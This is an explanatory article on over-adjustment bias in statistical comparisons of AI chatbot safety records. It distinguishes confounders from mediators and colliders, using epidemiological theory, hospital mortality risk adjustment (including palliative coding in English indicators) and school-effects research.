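# Over-adjustment when comparing AI safety records: confounders versus factors the developer controls

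## What over-adjustment is and how it hides a safety difference

Over-adjustment is an error in statistical comparison. Analysts who compare two groups usually correct for differences that existed from the start. They over-adjust when they also correct for something else, typically a variable that the thing under study has changed, and the correction removes or distorts part of the effect they wanted to measure. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, worked out much of the theory. The error matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people can't tell which of two AI products does more harm just by counting incidents. One product may serve schoolchildren and the other professional programmers, so some correction is necessary.

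A product here is the whole deployed service, which includes a trained neural network (the model) and the filters, features, default settings, access rules and enforcement around it. The developer is the company that builds and runs the product. An incident rate is the number of harmful events divided by a stated amount of use (the denominator), measured in users, conversations or messages. Adjustment is any step that compares products at equal values of some variable. It makes the comparison fairer when the variable describes what users brought with them, but it can erase the difference the analyst set out to find when the developer's choices have shaped the variable. The statistics are well established in other fields, but researchers have published very little on this problem for AI products, so applying the statistics to AI still relies mostly on reasoning.

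### One table, two right answers

Take two chatbots, A and B. All the numbers are invented.

| Product | Share of conversations that are long | Harmful events per 10,000 short conversations | Harmful events per 10,000 long conversations | Harmful events per 10,000 conversations overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |
| B | 60% | 1 | 10 | 6.4 |

B's overall rate is 6.4 (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10), more than twice A's 2.8 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10). Each is an average weighted by the product's shares of short and long conversations. An analyst who adjusts for length compares short conversations with short ones and long with long, and finds no difference. If both products had the same mix, such as 40% long conversations, both overall rates would be 4.6.

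Whether "no difference" is the right answer depends on why B's conversations run long. Suppose B's developer built it to keep people talking, with a question at the end of every reply and a notification when the user goes quiet. Then people who use B instead of A have longer conversations because of B, and come to harm more often because the conversations are longer. B's design causes an extra 3.6 harmful events per 10,000 conversations, and the adjusted comparison leaves all of them out. If A's conversations are short because A suggests a break after half an hour, the analyst has also denied A's developer credit for that feature.

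The same numbers could apply if the variable were whether the user was already in distress on arrival, instead of whether the conversation was long. In that case, 20% of A's conversations and 60% of B's would begin with someone in distress, perhaps because a counselling charity links to B from its website. People in distress would come to harm ten times as often as others, whichever product they used. Anyone who relied on the overall rates would blame B for the state in which its users arrived. The adjusted comparison would correctly show no difference between the products.

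An analyst who has only the table cannot know which story is true. Pearl (2013) recounts in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that statisticians took a long time to accept this. Simpson's paradox is the extreme case, in which an association changes direction when the data are split by a third variable. In 1981 Lindley and Novick showed that, for the same figures, the combined table is right in one context and the split table in another, and that no statistical criterion would warn an investigator who had picked the wrong one. Pearl gives the example of testing whether a treatment helps patients recover. The split table is right if the third variable is the patient's gender, which the treatment cannot have changed, but the combined table is right if it is blood pressure after treatment, which the treatment has altered.

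Pearl also states a theorem that explains the problem in the chatbot example. An action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The intuition that two products are equally safe if their rates match among short conversations and also among long ones depends on the same condition, which fails when a product makes conversations longer.

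Both stories are realistic for AI. Conversation length does seem to have a modest effect on harm. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), extending the conversations raised the mean score for concerning behaviour by 5.4%. Products also attract very different people. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compared how often users harassed 24 models in logged chats. Hostility in a user's first message, before the model had replied, ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, while hostility that followed a reply ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%. So most of the difference between models came from case mix, meaning the makeup of the users and needs that arrive before the product has affected them. Users abusing a model is very different from harm to a person, but the study is a rare measured example of both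 routes in the same data. Hostility that followed a reply still varied more than sixfold, and an adjustment that removed that variation would have hidden a real difference between models.

### Diagrams, and the parts a variable can play

Analysts cannot settle the matter from the numbers, so they need a way to write down what they believe causes what. *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research* (Greenland, Pearl and Robins, 1999) sets out the method that epidemiologists now use. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. Leaving out an arrow is a substantive claim that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

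The two chatbot stories then look like this:

- product → conversation length → harm
- product ← distress on arrival → harm

Two variables can be associated because one causes the other through a chain of forward arrows, as in the length story, or because they share a cause. Greenland and colleagues call any path that starts with an arrow pointing into the exposure (here, the product) a backdoor path. Their test is to erase every arrow that leaves the product and check whether any open path still connects product and harm. In the length story no open path remains, so the plain comparison was already sound. In the distress story the path through distress remains, and adjusting for distress closes it.

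Distress on arrival is a confounder because it affects both which product someone uses and whether they come to harm. In the first story, conversation length is a mediator because the product changes it, and that change causes or prevents harm. A collider is a variable that two others both cause. Being in a public incident database is a collider, for example, because a prominent report button in the product and a serious injury to the user each make an incident more likely to be recorded there.

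Colliders are the least intuitive, because adjusting for one creates an association that was not there. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. Among pairs with at least one tail, a head on the first coin guarantees a tail on the second. Greenland and colleagues describe this mistake in studies of whether oestrogen causes cancer of the womb lining. Some researchers stratified on uterine bleeding, which both oestrogen and the cancer can cause, hoping to remove a bias in who received a diagnosis. Within levels of bleeding, the association between oestrogen and cancer fell drastically. Greenland and colleagues judged that the stratification itself more plausibly caused the fall than any removal of bias did.

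The total effect is the full difference in harm from using one product instead of another, by every route. A direct effect is the difference that remains when a stated mediator is held at a fixed value. In the length example, the total effect of B compared with A is 3.6 harmful events per 10,000 conversations, and the direct effect at a fixed length is zero. Both figures are correct. A school choosing between the two products needs the total effect, while an engineer who suspects that B's replies are worse at any given length can learn from the direct effect. It is a mistake to report the direct effect as if it were the total effect.

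A variable's role also depends on which effect is being estimated. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, explains that if one factor confounds the effect of a second, then the second mediates the effect of the first, so the two effects need separate regressions. The same applies to product and conversation length. An analyst who asks whether long conversations cause harm must adjust for product, because the product affects length and may affect harm in other ways too. Even if that regression is flawless, its product coefficient is the wrong number for judging whether the product causes harm, because that question requires leaving length out.

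### Four data sets that look the same

Pearl's argument is about tables. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) illustrates it for regression with four simulated data sets that differ only in causal mechanism. Each has 100 points, with an exposure, an outcome and a third variable. In all four, the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of exposure, and the correlation between the exposure and the third variable is 0.7. Neither these statistics nor plots of exposure against outcome show which mechanism produced which data set.

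| Role of the third variable | Estimate without adjustment | Estimate with adjustment | True total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Collider | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| M-bias | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

Adjustment lowers the estimate in every case but is correct in only one. The results in the confounder and collider rows are almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.55, but the first is the true value and the second is an artefact. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect*, published in *Prevention Science* in 2000, makes the same point about mediation and confounding, which it describes as statistically identical and distinguishable only on conceptual grounds.

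M-bias, the last row of the table, is named for the shape of its diagram. Two unmeasured factors cause the third variable; one also causes the exposure, and the other also causes the outcome. Suppose enthusiasm for gadgets leads people to choose B and to join an online forum about chatbots, while loneliness leads people to join the forum and to come to harm. Enthusiasm and loneliness are unrelated in the general population. But forum members who did not join out of enthusiasm are more likely to have joined out of loneliness, so adjusting for membership creates a false association between product and harm. The bias in the table is small, and D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues cite several statisticians who think the pure form is very rare in practice.

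Their one practical suggestion is to look at time order. When they measured the third variable before the exposure, adjusting for it gave the correct total effect in every case except M-bias.

### Adjustment without a regression

An analyst can over-adjust without running a regression. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, count regression, stratification and restriction as forms of control, and each of them hides the difference between the two chatbots. A regression with length as a covariate gives a product coefficient of zero. Stratifying by length gives two comparisons, 1 against 1 and 10 against 10. An analyst who first drops very long conversations as outliers has used restriction, which leaves only short conversations to compare, and may not mention it in the write-up.

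The choice of denominator is the least visible of these because it doesn't require fitting a model or discarding any rows. Suppose a short conversation has 5 messages and a long one has 50, so that A's conversations average 14 messages and B's average 32. Dividing the overall rates of 2.8 and 6.4 by those averages gives 0.2 harmful events per 10,000 messages for both A and B, and the difference between them disappears.

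### The definition by Schisterman, Cole and Platt

Before 2009, epidemiologists used "overadjustment" loosely for almost any excessive control. Schisterman and colleagues divided the idea into overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment. They define overadjustment bias as control for an intermediate variable, or a descending proxy of one, on a causal path from exposure to outcome. Unnecessary adjustment is control that does not change the expected estimate of the total effect but may change its precision.

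A descending proxy is something that the intermediate variable causes, and that an analyst might measure in its place. Suppose a companion chatbot makes some users emotionally dependent, and the dependence leads to harm. No log records dependence, but logs do record messages per day, and dependent users send more of them. An analyst who adjusts for messages per day has adjusted partly for dependence. For the linear case the paper gives the size of the damage. Let *a* be the effect of the exposure on the intermediate variable, *b* the effect of the intermediate variable on the outcome, and *m* the strength with which the proxy tracks the intermediate variable. The true total effect is *ab*. After adjustment for the proxy the estimate is approximately

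*ab* / (1 + *m*²)

where all the random noise terms have a variance of one. At *m* = 1 half the effect disappears, and at *m* = 3 nine tenths of it does. A variable that feeds into dependence from outside, such as how much free time users had before they signed up, is an ascending proxy, and adjusting for it does no such damage.

Their example from real data concerns maternal smoking and newborn deaths. Linked US birth and death records for 1999 to 2001 included 10,035,444 live births with the necessary information; 12% of the mothers reported smoking, and 219 infants per 100,000 died within 28 days. Smokers' infants died 2.49 times as often as other infants. Stratifying by birth weight lowered that ratio to 2.03 and the excess deaths from 274 to 228 per 100,000. Researchers in this field often adjust for birth weight because it predicts death so well. But smoking affects how the fetus develops,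 and poor development leads both to low weight and to death. On that account, birth weight is a descending proxy, and adjusting for it removed a real harm of smoking, about a sixth of the excess deaths, from the estimate.

Schisterman and colleagues don't claim that the figures prove this account. They concede that a common rule of thumb, to adjust for any variable that changes the estimate, would have favoured adjusting for birth weight. The case against adjusting comes from knowledge of pregnancy. Similarly, an analyst of chatbot logs who sees a gap between products shrink after adjustment can't tell from the shrinkage alone whether the adjustment correctly removed confounding or wrongly held a mediator fixed.

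The smoking example has a further problem, because some conditions, such as malformations, both lower birth weight and kill. Birth weight then has two causes, smoking and malformation, which makes it a collider as well as a proxy. Conversation length can be a collider for chatbots in the same way. Lonely people talk for longer and are also at greater risk. Product A does nothing to prolong conversations, so its long conversations come mostly from lonely people. Product B's design also keeps many other people talking, so the users in its long conversations are less vulnerable as a group than those in A's. B will therefore look safer than it is when long conversations on the two products are compared. So even someone who wants the direct effect cannot get it by adjusting for length alone.

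Their simulations mostly concern unnecessary adjustment. They built a linear system in which each effect had a strength of 0.5, then adjusted for one extra variable at a time in samples of 100 to 100,000, repeating each run 1,000 times. Four of the extra variables should not cause bias in theory: one unrelated to anything else, one that causes only the exposure, one that the exposure causes but that affects nothing else, and one that causes only the outcome. None of the four biased the estimate at any sample size, and adjusting for them slightly improved precision in this system. Adjusting for a fifth variable, an effect of the outcome, did introduce bias. But in logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether an incident occurred, adjusting for a variable that causes only the outcome reduces precision.

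For AI products, the season of the year might be a harmless variable of this kind, if crises become more common in winter equally among the users of both products. Adjusting for it perhaps wastes some effort. Over-adjustment is a flaw in the structure of the comparison, and Schisterman and colleagues stress that even an infinite sample would not remove it. A developer who adjusts for a mediator gets a very precise but wrong estimate even with a billion logged conversations.

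### Is the definition too narrow?

Under a strict reading of the 2009 definition, the oestrogen researchers who stratified on bleeding did not over-adjust, because bleeding is a collider, not an intermediate variable. The definition also excludes M-bias. This distinction seems odd, since in all these cases the analyst has added a variable and moved further from the truth. Schisterman and colleagues knew about colliders but classed them under selection bias. Other authors use "over-adjustment" more broadly. *The curse of dimensionality* applies the term to both colliders and mediators, while noting that methodologists disagree about its meaning.

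In 2021 Lu joined the three original authors, Cole, Platt and Schisterman, in proposing a unified definition in *Revisiting Overadjustment Bias*. It has four types: adjustment for a mediator, for a collider, for an instrument (a variable that affects the outcome only through the exposure) and for a descendant of the outcome. In 2009 adjustment for an instrument had counted as merely unnecessary. The wider usage is more practical for comparing AI products, because a regulator who has been misled about a product's safety gains little from learning that the error was technically a selection bias. Over-adjustment here therefore means adjusting for a variable in a way that removes or distorts part of the effect being measured.

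A second criticism is of the 2009 paper's claim that adjusting for a mediator will typically pull an estimate towards the null (no effect). Many later papers repeated this claim, but in *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) object that it holds only when the effect through the mediator has the same direction as the combined effect through all other routes. In their simulation, more education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total. That total includes a protective effect, because education reduces smoking, which lowers the risk. Adjusting for smoking removes the protective effect, and the estimate rises to 13 points.

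Over-adjustment can even reverse the ranking of two chatbots. If B's invented rates were instead 0.5 harmful events per 10,000 short conversations and 8 per 10,000 long ones, B would have a lower rate than A at either length. But with 60% of its conversations long, B's overall rate would be 5.0, still well above A's 2.8. If B's design makes them long, people who use B are harmed more often than they would be with A, yet B looks safer after adjusting for length. An analyst therefore cannot treat an adjusted figure as a cautious lower bound on the true difference.

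Smit and colleagues add that whether an adjustment counts as over-adjustment depends on the stated question, since the same adjustment may be proper for estimating a direct effect. Researchers often leave the question unstated. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* examined 84 reviews in a field where the problem is well known, and found that four clearly defined both their confounders and their mediators and two included a causal diagram.

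## The hospital rule: adjust only for what the patient brings

Health-services researchers faced over-adjustment long before anyone compared AI products. A hospital that takes the sickest patients in a city will have a higher death rate than its neighbours, however good its staff are, so comparing plain death rates is unfair to it. But hospitals also make some patients sicker, through infections, falls and mistakes. An analyst who adjusts for how ill patients were at their worst excuses the hospital for harm it caused. The field therefore settled on adjusting for what was true of the patient when care began and treating whatever happens afterwards as part of the result.

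### A line drawn at admission

The American Heart Association published an influential version of the rule in January 2006, when public reports on hospitals' results were multiplying. Krumholz, Brindis, Brush and colleagues (2006) listed seven attributes that the statistical models behind such reports should have. Most are ordinary good practice, such as defining the patient sample clearly and disclosing the methods. A more specific one is that the analyst should choose a reference time "before which covariates are derived and after which outcomes are measured". Covariates are the variables to adjust for.

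Hospital care cannot affect which conditions a patient had before admission, so those conditions cannot mediate the care's effect. They may well be confounders, in which case the analyst should adjust for them. Simulations by D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues pointed to the same conclusion, except in the case of M-bias.

Krumholz and colleagues also ask for a standardised period for counting outcomes. If analysts counted only deaths in hospital, a hospital could improve its figures by sending dying patients home sooner. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, therefore counts deaths within 30 days of admission.

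In *Risk Adjustment and Risk Stratification in Quality Measurement* (2023), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, applies this standard to the design of quality measures. It advises that risk factors should be present at the start of care, because otherwise designers may adjust for the results of poor care. CMS gives the example of kidney failure. A patient who arrives with failing kidneys is at greater risk in any hospital, so the model should adjust for it. If poor care after admission caused the kidney failure, adjusting for it would be inappropriate. The same diagnosis can therefore be a confounder or a mediator, depending on whether the patient arrived with it or poor care caused it. CMS makes an exception for measures that adjust for time at risk, such as infections per day of catheter use.

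The line is less sharp in practice. CMS gives the example of a timing criterion under which a risk factor occurs within 24 hours of admission, so the baseline can reflect up to a day of the hospital's own care.

CMS also wants risk factors to be independent of the quality of care. A factor passes this test if patients who have it would do worse even if everyone received the same care. Age usually passes. If patients with some characteristic also tend to get worse care, adjusting for that characteristic would hide the worse care, so the agency recommends reporting their results separately instead. Whether poverty belongs in this category has long been disputed. Designers should write down how they think each factor relates to the outcome before they analyse any data. *Risk Adjustment/Stratification Procedures*, CMS's web guidance, accepts that a computer search of a large database can suggest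 further factors, but warns that some of the relationships will be spurious.

Some outcomes should not be risk-adjusted at all. "Never events" are serious errors, such as operating on the wrong leg, that safety systems should prevent for every patient. A frail patient may be more likely to die of pneumonia, but frailty does not excuse these errors. The National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses quality measures, advises against risk-adjusting never events in *Developing and Testing Risk Adjustment Models for Social and Functional Status-Related Risk* (2021), because they are largely preventable and point to a fault in the provider's safety systems.

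### Complications and illnesses that came through the door

To apply the rule, analysts need to know when each illness began, and insurance claims did not always show this. Medicare's models used to count any diagnosis from the 12 months before admission as pre-existing. If a diagnosis appeared only on the claim for the stay itself, and clinicians had listed it as a possible complication of care, an algorithm dropped it. This avoided over-adjustment by keeping complications out of the models, but it also dropped the diagnosis for patients who had arrived with the condition. The hospitals that admitted them got no allowance for it, so some confounding remained.

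In 2007 CMS began requiring most hospitals to mark whether each diagnosis on a claim was present on admission. In *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims*, Triche, Xin and colleagues (2021) ran six Medicare models for death and unplanned readmission, first with the old algorithm and then with the marks. The patients were 65 or over and had entered hospital with a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia between July 2015 and June 2018. Each measure covered more than 4,100 hospitals.

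The C statistic in the table is the probability that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The last column covers hospitals with at least 25 cases and leaves out the small rural hospitals that did not have to use the marks.

| Measure | Admissions | C statistic, old algorithm | C statistic, with marks | Hospitals that moved one fifth of the ranking |
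|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, death | 491,366 | 0.728 | 0.774 | 26.4% |
| Heart failure, death | 1,055,330 | 0.684 | 0.694 | 16.8% |
| Pneumonia, death | 1,330,877 | 0.720 | 0.743 | 28.4% |
| Heart attack, readmission | 502,198 | 0.658 | 0.662 | 9.6% |
| Heart failure, readmission | 1,252,347 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 7.3% |
| Pneumonia, readmission | 1,395,870 | 0.637 | 0.638 | 9.6% |

With the marks, the models could include more of each patient's conditions. In the mortality model, the average number of conditions per admission rose from 6.5 to 7.1 for heart attack and from 8.1 to 9.3 for pneumonia. Predictions of death improved modestly, and predictions of readmission hardly improved. The average change in a hospital's death rate was small, yet over a quarter of hospitals moved to a neighbouring fifth of the ranking for heart attack or pneumonia deaths. Whether a diagnosis is counted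 as something the patient arrived with can therefore matter a good deal to an individual hospital.

The higher C statistics are weaker evidence for the marks than they look. Complications also predict death, often very well, so a model that wrongly included them would probably score higher still. The main reason to use the marks is that they separate conditions present at admission from those that arose later. This depends on accurate reporting by hospitals, which Triche and colleagues did not check. They cite a 2011 study in which the marks were consistent with a blinded review of the medical record in 74.3% of cases, and a 2009 study of an Australian coding system that found 93.4% agreement.

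### When care has no beginning

A family doctor may look after someone with diabetes and heart failure for decades, so this kind of care has no admission day to serve as the reference time. Medicare uses the start of a calendar year instead. *Adjustment for Social Risk Factors in a Measure of Clinician Quality* (Lipska, Altaf and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure that counts unplanned hospital admissions among people aged 65 or over with at least two of nine chronic conditions. Its 2018 data cover 4,659,922 patients assigned to 58,435 clinicians or practices.

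The model adjusts for age and 47 clinical and frailty variables. It adjusts for the chronic conditions patients have at the start of the year but not for changes during the year. Clinicians who treat diabetes, depression or lung disease well should keep more of their patients out of hospital, and Lipska and colleagues want the measure to "reflect their success rather than adjust for it". Someone whose diabetes comes under control in March still counts as a diabetic patient all year, so the clinician gets credit for each admission avoided. The unadjusted rate was 39.1 admissions per 100 person-years. Clinicians still differed after adjustment, with the middle half having rates between 36.5 and 41.8.

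A yearly reference time has a weakness. Suppose a practice neglects a patient's diabetes in 2018 and kidney disease follows. Any resulting admissions in 2018 count against the practice. In the 2019 analysis, however, the kidney disease is present at the outset, so the model adjusts for harm the practice caused the year before. The reference time prevents adjustment only for what happens after it, and when a provider has treated a patient for years, much of its influence may come before.

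### Where doctors look harder, patients look sicker

The timing rule also assumes that the record describes only the patient, but the record depends partly on the doctors, since an illness isn't recorded until somebody looks for it.

Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010), in *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, used people who moved house as a natural experiment. They sorted US regions into fifths by Medicare spending on people in the last six months of life, a measure of how intensively local doctors practise. They followed 51,914 Medicare patients who moved between 2001 and 2003. Before moving, patients from the same fifth mostly had similar numbers of diagnoses, whether or not they later moved to a more intensive region.

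After the move they diverged. People who moved within the least intensive fifth of regions had 61.7% more diagnoses by the end, because everyone was getting older. Those who moved from it to a more intensive region had 100.8% more. Each step up by one fifth added 5.9% to the risk score that Medicare uses to adjust payments to insurers. It's unlikely that people's health happened to get much worse just when they moved to more intensive regions.

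Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues (2013), in *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment*, showed how this affects comparisons of death rates. They used 2007 claims for 5,153,877 patients in 306 regions, and measured how closely doctors watched their patients by the number of visits in the last six months of life, which ranged from 10 to 59 across regions. Regions with more visits recorded many more diagnoses, but their death rates, adjusted for age, sex and race, were about the same as elsewhere. There were 50.0 deaths per 1,000 in the fifth of regions with the most visits and 51.0 in the fifth with the fewest.

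Then they adjusted for recorded illness in the standard way, and the rates became 46.4 in the regions with the most visits and 56.3 in those with the fewest. The adjustment had turned almost no difference into an apparent 18% advantage for the high-visit regions. Patients there looked sicker in their records, so the model predicted more deaths, and an ordinary number of deaths then looked low. The gap largely disappeared once Wennberg and colleagues removed the part of recorded illness that visit rates could predict. KFF Health News's *Dartmouth Study Questions Widely Used Risk-Adjustment Methods* compares two cities using Medicare's own risk score. Standard adjustment gave the Salt Lake City region 59.3 deaths per 1,000 and Miami 32.6; after the correction for visits, the figures were 51.8 and 47.3.

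Recorded illness is a collider here, because true illness and local medical habits both cause it. If two patients each have four recorded diagnoses, but one lives in a region where doctors look harder for illness, the other is probably sicker, because doctors found four illnesses with little searching. Matching patients on recorded diagnoses therefore means comparing healthier people in the first region with sicker people in the second. A diagnosis made a full year before admission can cause this bias, so an early reference time does not remove it.

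Ignoring the diagnoses would also be a mistake, because much of what they record is real. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues (2017), in *Adjusting Risk Adjustment*, also studied people who moved, and attributed 50% of the geographic variation in measured health to local diagnostic practice. The rest reflects differences between patients, which a fair comparison must adjust for. They calculated a correction for each region, which ranged from lowering Miami's average risk score by 13% to raising that of St. Paul, Minnesota, by 10%. Patients in McAllen, Texas, scored as 25% sicker than patients in El Paso before the correction and 15% sicker after it.

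Wennberg and colleagues could subtract everything associated with visits because they found no relation between visits and death rates. Finkelstein and colleagues, however, found that doctors tend to diagnose more intensively in places where people really are less healthy. If so, the subtraction removes some real differences in illness along with differences in doctors' habits.

### The palliative care code in England

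Two mortality indicators for English hospitals have treated palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of cure, in opposite ways. Both are observed-to-expected ratios, which divide a hospital's deaths by the number a model predicts from its case mix. The Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio (HSMR), which the company Dr Foster made well known and Telstra Health UK now produces, long adjusted for palliative care. The Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), which the National Health Service (NHS) publishes, has never done so.

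There is a reasonable case for adjusting. Some hospitals admit many people who are coming in to die, perhaps because the area has few alternatives. The National Quality Board's *Report from the Steering Group* (July 2010), which came out of a national review of hospital death rates, sets out the reasoning behind the SHMI's design. It reports that the proportion of deaths that occurred in hospital varied from 44% to 78%, partly for this reason. Without adjustment, a hospital at the upper end of that range would look bad because of something it didn't control.

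But whether a dying patient has a palliative care code also depends on the hospital. According to Telstra's *Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022), the share of hospital stays with the code ranged from 0.9% to 5.7% across the country, and NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) were more likely to record it if they had a palliative team on site. The code is therefore a mixed variable, reflecting both what patients bring and what the provider does. The problem was worse because the HSMR flagged the whole stay if the code appeared at any point. Someone who arrived with treatable pneumonia, deteriorated under poor care and spent the last two days under the palliative team would be given a high predicted risk of death.

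In an invented example, a hospital has 100 deaths and the model expects 100, so the ratio is 1.00. Staff then add the palliative code to 100 patients whose predicted risk of death was 5%. If the code multiplies predicted risk by four, about the difference in death rates Telstra found among patients with blood poisoning, these patients contribute 20 expected deaths instead of 5. Expected deaths rise to 115 in total and the ratio falls to 0.87, although the same people have died.

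Something like this may have happened at three hospital trusts in one English region in 2008. Brian Jarman, a founder of the academic unit that calculated the HSMR, testified in June 2011 to the public inquiry into failures of care at one of them, Mid Staffordshire. According to HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, he said palliative coding at the three trusts rose sharply during 2008. By the third quarter it had reached about 30% of patients at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40% at George Eliot and 78% at Walsall. Jarman called this a "concerted effort" and said the trusts were in effect removing deaths from their record. That was his allegation, not a finding of the inquiry, and a change in the national coding rules the year before the rise had allowed wider use of the code. The regional health authority declined to comment on whether it had encouraged the practice.

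The ratings were hard to believe. Hawkes (2010), in *Patient coding and the ratings game*, notes that Dr Foster ranked Mid Staffordshire the ninth safest hospital trust in England in 2009, the year the regulator called it "appalling". The trust's ratio for deaths after a broken hip was 19.87, against a national average of 100. Hawkes blames differences in how hospitals assign diagnostic codes generally, not just the palliative code.

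The National Quality Board group decided that the SHMI should include a variable only if it plausibly affects mortality, hospitals can reasonably be assumed not to control it, and it has no known recording problems that clear guidelines couldn't fix. Palliative care failed because of how it was recorded. The group admitted that leaving it out would hurt some hospitals and called the decision a "temporary expedient" until better coding guidance arrived. In 2026 the SHMI still doesn't adjust for palliative care, and NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) gives the same reason: trusts vary considerably in how they record it. NHS Digital publishes each trust's palliative coding rates next to the SHMI, so readers can take them into account even though they don't affect the ratio.

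The HSMR took longer to reach the same position. In 2022 Telstra tried removing the palliative care code and found that the model for every diagnosis group predicted deaths less well. It recommended keeping the code, saying its effect was too great to ignore. But better prediction doesn't show that the model should adjust for the code. Staff often call in the palliative team because they expect the patient to die, so the code would predict death whether or not the hospital had caused the decline.

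Telstra also considered counting the code only if it applied on admission, as Krumholz and colleagues' standard would suggest. In 2021/22 that would have reduced the flagged share of stays from 2.8% to 1.5% in the diagnosis groups the HSMR covers, but the gap between the trusts with the highest and lowest shares would have stayed at 2.6 percentage points. Setting a reference time excludes codes that staff add later, but hospitals can still differ in how they record the earlier ones.

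The company has since changed its mind, and its new version, HSMR+, leaves the adjustment out. In a sponsored article, Telstra Health UK reports that a review it commissioned from the health researcher Simon Jones found that the adjustment could introduce bias. Leaving it out makes hospitals that care for many dying people look worse than they are, but including it makes hospitals that code generously look better. The English indicators now leave it out because hospitals partly control how they code.

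### Without an admission desk or a medical record

Much of this applies to AI products. For any variable, analysts can ask who recorded it and whether it was already true of the user before the product could affect it. They can set out their causal assumptions before looking at the data, avoid adjusting for a variable just because it predicts the outcome, and report a doubtful variable next to the result instead of adjusting for it. The argument about never events also seems to apply. If a product should never give a child instructions for self-harm, a developer can't excuse it by saying that its users ask for them more often.

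But AI products rarely have anything like a hospital admission. People open a chatbot for a minute, leave, and return daily for a year. The study of hostility towards 24 models treated the user's first message as the starting point, which works for a single conversation. But a returning user's first message today may reflect what the product said last week, much as diabetes neglected one year becomes part of the case mix the next.

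The lack of a medical record is probably the harder problem. Hospital patients arrive with a history that other professionals have written in shared codes, for an insurer that can demand extra information such as present-on-admission marks. An AI developer learns about its users mainly from its own sign-up form, logs and classifiers (programs that label text). Like a Miami doctor, the developer will find more vulnerable users the harder it looks for them.

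Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B each have 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are in distress on arrival. On both products 1% of distressed users and 0.1% of the others come to harm, which makes 19 harmed users each. A's classifier detects 800 of the distressed users and B's detects 400, with no false alarms. An analyst pools the data and calculates expected harm from the flags:

| Product | Users flagged as distressed | Users harmed | Expected number harmed | Observed-to-expected ratio |
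|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 19 | 20.7 | 0.92 |
| B | 400 | 19 | 17.3 | 1.10 |

The products are equally safe and serve equally vulnerable people, but the difference between their classifiers now makes B appear to do about a fifth more harm than A. Running one classifier over both sets of logs would only partly fix this, because people will report more distress to a chatbot that asks how they are feeling. An outside researcher with access to both sets of logs could also check by studying people who switch products, as Song and colleagues did with people who moved house.

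## Stating the question and sorting the variables

Before sorting any variables, an analyst needs to know who will use the answer. A father choosing a chatbot for his daughter wants to know what would happen to her on each product, which is a total effect. The analyst should compare users who were like her when they started, without adjusting for anything the product then did to them, such as keeping them talking until two in the morning. An engineer who suspects that an update made replies about medication worse needs a direct effect, estimated by comparing replies to the same message at the same point in a conversation. A regulator considering a fine wants to know how much harm follows from one developer's decisions, perhaps including a decision to advertise to lonely teenagers. This question is harder to classify because it involves both cause and blame.

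The data often exist before anyone has chosen a question. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. California required companies to report disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving during a test. Each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, so its disengagement rate reflected where it drove as well as how well its cars drove. The state describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. Lin and colleagues ask anyone making a comparative claim to specify the capability at issue, the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use, the process that produced the data and the comparator. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), written for American courts, likewise tells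 expert witnesses to start from a clear research question.

A usable question for comparing chatbots A and B might be, "Among adults who start using a general-purpose chatbot this year, how many more per 10,000 would come to serious harm within six months if they all used B instead of A?" An analyst can tell from this wording to adjust for age at sign-up but not for conversation length.

### Two effects of the same school

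Education researchers had this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when governments began to hold schools to account for results. Britain published each school's examination results to help parents choose, and some American states paid bonuses to schools with unusually good scores. Critics wanted the figures adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, and researchers disagreed for more than two decades about how to do it. Raudenbush and Willms (1995), in *The Estimation of School Effects*, argued that parents and officials needed different numbers. They treated a pupil's result as a sum:

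*result = overall average + school practice + school context + pupil's background + chance*

Practice means leadership, curriculum, use of resources and teaching. Context means what the staff do not control, such as the wealth of the other pupils' families and local unemployment. The Type A effect is practice plus context. It measures how much better a child does at this school than the same child would do at a typical one. The Type B effect is practice alone. It compares the school with another that has an identical context and staff of average effectiveness.

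Suppose that context adds 5 points at school X and practice adds 2, while at school Y context subtracts 3 points and practice adds 4. A parent should choose X, because its Type A effect is 7 and Y's is 1. An official handing out bonuses should favour Y's staff, because Y's Type B effect is 4 and X's is 2. The analyst should therefore adjust for the wealth of the other pupils' families when answering the official, but not when answering the parent. Both answers need an adjustment for the child's own background, because moving to another school changes a child's classmates but not the child's family.

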